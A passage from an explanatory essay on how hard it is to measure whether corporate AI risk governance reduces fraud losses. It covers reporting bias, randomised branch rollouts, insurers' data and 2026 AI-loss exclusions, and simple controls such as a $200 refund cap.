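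A simple comparison could also give the wrong answer. Organisations with good monitoring discover more attacks, so they may report more losses than organisations that never notice theirs. Organisations that can afford a risk department also differ from others in many ways, including how attractive they are to attackers. A large company could get better evidence by introducing the procedure in randomly chosen branches a year before the rest, and having the same outside team count the fraud in all of them.

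Insurers may be in the best position to study this, because they receive claims from many companies and ask applicants about their security. But an insurer that excludes AI losses will receive few claims for them, so the 2026 exclusions could delay the evidence insurers need to set a fair price.

The evidence for some individual controls is better. If the software works, a $200 cap limits each automatic refund whether or not the shop has a risk committee. It's much less clear that the committee, the risk tolerance and the paperwork make organisations choose such controls more often, or stop a launch they would otherwise have approved.
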